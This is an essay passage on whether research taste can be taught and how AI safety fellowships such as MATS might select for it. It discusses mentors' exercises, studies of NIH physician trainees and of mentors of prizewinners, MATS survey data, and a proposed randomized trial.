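An assessor's interest in the problem can affect how an open-ended research task is judged, whereas an olympiad contestant gets full marks for a correct proof even if the marker finds the problem dull. Nanda gives applicants a long list of problems he finds exciting and says he will be keener on work that matches his interests. That is sensible for a mentor who will spend months on the project, but it rewards shared priorities as well as good judgement. A safe choice from the list also reveals less about an applicant's ability to find problems.

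Averaging several assessors' scores would remove some of the noise. If any two assessors' scores for the same projects have a correlation of 0.3, and a single assessor's score has a validity of 0.25, the average of three assessors' scores would have a validity of about 0.34. Averaging wouldn't correct a mistaken view of what matters that all three shared, so at least one should come from outside the mentor's own line of research.

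Assessors can also score an applicant's reasoning separately from whether they agree with the decision it led to. Two people who disagree about the value of interpretability can still agree that an applicant ignored an obvious alternative explanation. In a structured interview, assessors could ask every applicant which result would have made them abandon their project, and score the answers against examples written in advance. A programme could also ask applicants to predict the result of an experiment that a mentor has run but not yet published. The prediction would be right or wrong regardless of the assessor's opinion of the applicant, though the mentor would still have chosen the question.

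## Can research taste be taught?

Training can change the kind of research people do for the rest of their careers. The best evidence comes from physicians who spent two or three years at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the Vietnam War. There is much less evidence that training makes people better at choosing problems, and nobody seems to have tested the exercises that alignment researchers recommend. A fellowship can reasonably select for ability and train judgement if newcomers can learn taste, but otherwise it has to find people who already have it.

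### How Nanda thinks people learn taste

Nanda compares a beginner's intuition to an untrained neural network, which guesses badly but improves with examples. Researchers get very few examples, especially of how a choice of problem turned out. He therefore expects people to get good at designing experiments long before they get good at choosing projects, and thinks beginners should rely on a mentor for that choice.

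A mentor can answer in minutes a question that would take months of research. Nanda suggests that before students ask a mentor whether to run experiment A or B, they should predict what the mentor will say and why. If the prediction is wrong, they find out what the mentor knew or noticed, repeat the mentor's argument in their own words and ask what they have missed. Students can also guess a paper's methods and results before reading them, although published papers mostly report what worked.

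He also recommends that researchers write down predictions about their own projects and, when a project fails, ask whether the cause was bad luck, poor execution or bad judgement. Some of the people he mentors start out too attached to flawed ideas, and watching a few of those ideas fail tends to help.

Nanda warns that taste from other fields often transfers poorly and can come with counterproductive habits. The poor transfer fits this account, since mathematicians develop their intuition from mathematical examples. Some parts of taste, such as distrusting an appealing hypothesis, probably transfer better than a sense of which problems matter.

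### Olah's exercises

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah also blames slow feedback. Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, suggests five ways to get rougher feedback on many more ideas:

1. Write a list of research ideas and ask a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10. Reflect on the ratings, then discuss any remaining disagreements.
2. When other people try an idea that was on the list, compare their results with what you expected.
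3. Ask nearby researchers how they pick problems and what their "big picture" of research is.
4. Read about the history of science, and consider why some researchers pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored.
5. Work out where your own taste and your community's have been wrong in the past few years. Then make the best case for a neighbouring group of researchers with different taste.

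The second exercise is useful because most researchers have far more ideas than they can try. In *my research logfile*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini published his old ideas about attacking machine learning systems, stopping at 2019 so that he could judge them with hindsight. He had pursued only about one in five of the ideas he thought good enough to write down. He could get feedback on the rest only if someone else tried them.

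The first exercise provides feedback fastest, but it depends on the mentor's judgement. A mentor might pick the better of two proposals about 62% of the time, which is the rough estimate from the *TASTE* experiment before any discussion. Each judgement would then give a student roughly (2 × 0.62 − 1)², or 6%, of the information in a certain answer, so the student would need about 17 judgements to learn as much.

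That is still worthwhile if the alternative is a four-month project. But if a mentor consistently overrates elegant theory, a diligent student will learn to overrate it too. A second mentor with different interests would help, as would the fifth exercise.

Some researchers who responded to Olah thought mentors could do harm. Christian Szegedy said most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that people had initially dismissed most of his best work. Sergey Gorbunov advised junior researchers not to listen to their advisers at all, then admitted that his own advice could be overturned in the same way. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's view but warned of survivorship bias, because we rarely hear from people who ignored good advice and failed. He also suspected that many PhD students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start.

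Olah also describes some common mistakes. Researchers get attached to the problem they happened to start with, so every year or two they should spend a week or two listing the most promising directions and asking which they would choose if starting again. Others wait for a perfect problem before they know the field, when they would learn more by helping with someone else's project. Students whose interests differ from their adviser's tend to choose compromise projects. Olah thinks they should either move or adopt the group's interests for a while and practise good taste within them.

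He calls all this a rough note. His evidence is that he thinks his own taste has improved, and that the exercises have helped the occasional person he mentored.

### Physicians who trained at the NIH

From 1953, the NIH brought young physicians to its campus to do research under its scientists. During the Vietnam War, taking part also counted as military service, so many physicians with no particular wish to become researchers applied. By one informal account, nearly 80% of eligible graduates applied in 1971, up from about 20% in 1963.

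Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019), in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, followed all 3,075 men who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended and 1,146 didn't. All of them had applied and passed a first screen, but those who attended still had stronger records. For example, they averaged 1.0 earlier publications, compared with 0.6 for the others.

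To make the groups comparable, the researchers estimated each man's chance of getting in from his publications, medical school, honours and other information on file. They then gave more weight to men whose outcome was unusual for their record. A finalist who had an 80% chance of a place but didn't get one would count five times (1 divided by 0.2), because few men with records like his were in the comparison group.

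| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Difference after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job in research | 69% | 46% | +17 percentage points |
| Last job in research | 52% | 30% | +19 percentage points |
| Papers published after training | 78 | 37 | 64% more |
| Joined the research elite | 7.7% | 2.2% | +2.5 percentage points |

The "research elite" are people who won a Nobel Prize, joined a national academy or received one of two prestigious forms of funding. According to the paper's summary, attending made physicians twice as likely to take a research job, but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of probabilities was only 1.5, even before weighting.

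Attending also changed the type of research people did. It increased the number of basic science papers most, followed by clinical trials and papers linking laboratory work to disease, and made little difference to other clinical papers. This is some evidence about taste, because people who do a different type of research are choosing different problems, but it doesn't show that they chose better ones. Attending increased the number of highly cited papers by only slightly more than it increased the number of papers overall, so most of the additional highly cited papers came from publishing more.

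Weighting can't correct for anything the interviewers noticed that wasn't on file. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the interviewers could spot future scientists. They cite a Texas medical school that had to admit 50 students it had rejected after interviews. Those students did about as well as the rest. The NIH effect was also at least as large among finalists who had published nothing.

In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues quote a member of the selection committee who found choosing "extremely difficult" because very few applicants had done any research. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got his place largely because he had studied literature. His interviewer's wife, a poet, complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books.

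These are good reasons to think the interviewers were poor judges of talent. The researchers also argue that interviewers could hardly have assessed an applicant's aptitude for a particular style of research. This argument is less convincing, because a laboratory head only had to ask what an applicant was interested in, so some of the difference in style could have existed before training.

Rejected finalists usually trained elsewhere, and their training was only about six months shorter on average, so the content of the NIH programme probably mattered more than the amount of training. One of its scientists stressed that trainees should work on problems they chose themselves instead of their supervisor's research. Working this way gives practice in choosing problems, but the trainees also had talented peers and a prestigious employer, and the data can't separate these influences.

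### Students of future prizewinners

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried another way to separate teaching from selection. Famous scientists attract strong students, so the researchers compared mentors before any of them was famous. They matched each future prizewinner with mentors who had similar records on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank, then compared students who had graduated before the prize. If similar mentors attract similar students, any later difference between the students should reflect what they learned.

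Students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize as other students. Both groups had started in jobs at similarly ranked universities. After allowing for other differences, such as the students' own citations and co-authors, the figure was about 2.1. Ma and colleagues suggest that the future prizewinners passed on tacit knowledge, or skills that are hard to write down, such as how to select a problem and frame a question.

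But a mentor who is unusually good at judging problems may also be unusually good at judging students, and matching mentors on their public records can't rule this out. A prizewinning mentor can also nominate former students for prizes, even many years after they leave. Uzzi told Chemistry World that having such a mentor "doubled or quadrupled" the chance of a superstar career. The study can't establish that the mentor was the cause, and its adjusted estimate for superstar status was only about 1.5.

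Students of the other mentors were ahead for roughly the first ten years, with 37 citations a year compared with 28, and then fell behind. If good mentoring takes that long to show, a fellowship that judges mentors by their fellows' early papers could favour the wrong mentors.

Ma and colleagues also found that students did best when they co-wrote few of their papers with their mentor and worked on different topics. They conclude that success requires intellectual independence. But the co-authorship finding may partly reflect how many papers a student writes in total. If two students each write five papers with a mentor, one who leaves research after ten papers has shared half of them, while one who writes 200 in total has shared 2.5%.

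Other studies of mentors separate teaching from selection less well. *Birth of prominent scientists* reports that people who entered science with a highly productive researcher were about 2.5 times as likely to become highly productive themselves, but productive researchers can choose the most promising newcomers. *The role of mentorship in protégé performance* follows mathematicians over many generations, but it measures how many students they trained, not the quality of their research.

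*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) covers 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical fields, who had trained both as graduate students and as postdocs. Postdoctoral mentors mattered more to their success than graduate mentors, and researchers who combined ideas from the two did better. This suggests that people can still learn a lot after their doctorate. But postdoctoral mentors also know more than graduate mentors about the people they accept, so they may just select better.

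### What MATS fellows say they gained

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 (46%) responded. Of those who had got past a first interview for a job, 49% said MATS had helped by improving their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognise. The percentages fit a group of about 39 people, so the 49% is about 19 people out of nearly 160 alumni.

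The question combined research skills with technical ones, so some of the 19 may have meant coding. People who had left the field were probably less likely to reply, and alumni can only guess how they would have developed without the fellowship. One thought they would probably have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, and another complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a talk had taken time away from research.

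The comments provide some support for Nanda's account. One person said the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". In the survey, 72% considered mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. Alumni generally got less from mentors who had little time or experience.

Fellows in the winter 2023–24 programme rated their own research taste as improving by an average of 1.35 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.93 for breadth of knowledge and 1.53 for technical depth. It makes sense that taste would improve less than knowledge over about ten weeks. But self-ratings are weak evidence of taste, because people become confident in their taste early.

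### Can people pick up taste on the job?

When Kidd and Habryka argued about standards at MATS, Kidd said that most of the technical mentors Habryka rated highly seemed to select for research ability and to think that people could learn strategy and taste on the job. Habryka agreed that people often can. They disagreed more about whether motivation can be taught, since Habryka worried about recruiting people who didn't seem to care deeply about the dangers of AI.

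The mentors are probably right about designing experiments and interpreting results, because a working researcher gets feedback on these every week. But a researcher may get little practice at choosing problems. In the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors most often shaped their fellows' projects, and some assigned the topic. A fellow who then takes a job on a senior researcher's project could work for years without choosing a problem.

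People also learn what the job rewards. Another participant in the discussion, who has mentored MATS fellows, recalled a three-month internship in 2017 that he spent mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety. It produced a few blog posts, and he believes it encouraged him to think more deeply afterwards. He pointed out that fellows' careers benefit most from projects that are easy to show, even if their mentors would prefer them to spend the time thinking.

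Taste may be worth selecting for even if people can learn it. Suppose one applicant starts with a taste score of 3 and another with 6. If training adds three points to each, they finish with 6 and 9, and the second is still the better choice. Initial taste stops mattering only if training brings both to about the same level. The NIH study measured the average effect of training, so it can't show whether early differences in taste persist.

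### A trial of the exercises

MATS could test the exercises in its ordinary programme by randomly assigning half the mentors to spend an hour a week on them with their fellows. Each fellow would list some ideas, predict the mentor's ratings, hear the real ones and discuss the differences. The other mentors would spend the same hour on their fellows' current projects, so both groups would get equal attention. Assigning mentors instead of fellows would stop people who share a mentor from picking up the exercises from each other. It would reduce precision only slightly, because MATS has almost as many mentors as fellows.

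Outside researchers could rate the fellows' project proposals without knowing which group each fellow was in. A fellow's own mentor shouldn't judge the results, because the exercises teach fellows to agree with that mentor. Fellows could also predict the results of unpublished experiments. The organisers would first need to check that experienced alignment researchers can do better than guessing at this, because the experts in Wen's study of research ideas couldn't.

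With 60 fellows in each group, chance would typically move the difference between the groups by 0.18 standard deviations. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about half a standard deviation, which is a lot to expect from an hour a week. Running it for four cohorts would lower the detectable improvement to about a quarter of a standard deviation. MATS could also check whether fellows with high coding or taste scores at entry improved more than the others, and a few years later review the problems fellows had chosen for themselves.

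A lottery could test the fellowship as a whole. Azoulay and colleagues recommend building evaluation into training programmes from the start, especially those with more applicants than places. MATS had 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026. If it filled spare places at random from such a list and followed everyone on the list for several years, it could compare those who got a place with equally promising people who didn't, without having to guess which qualities the selectors had noticed.
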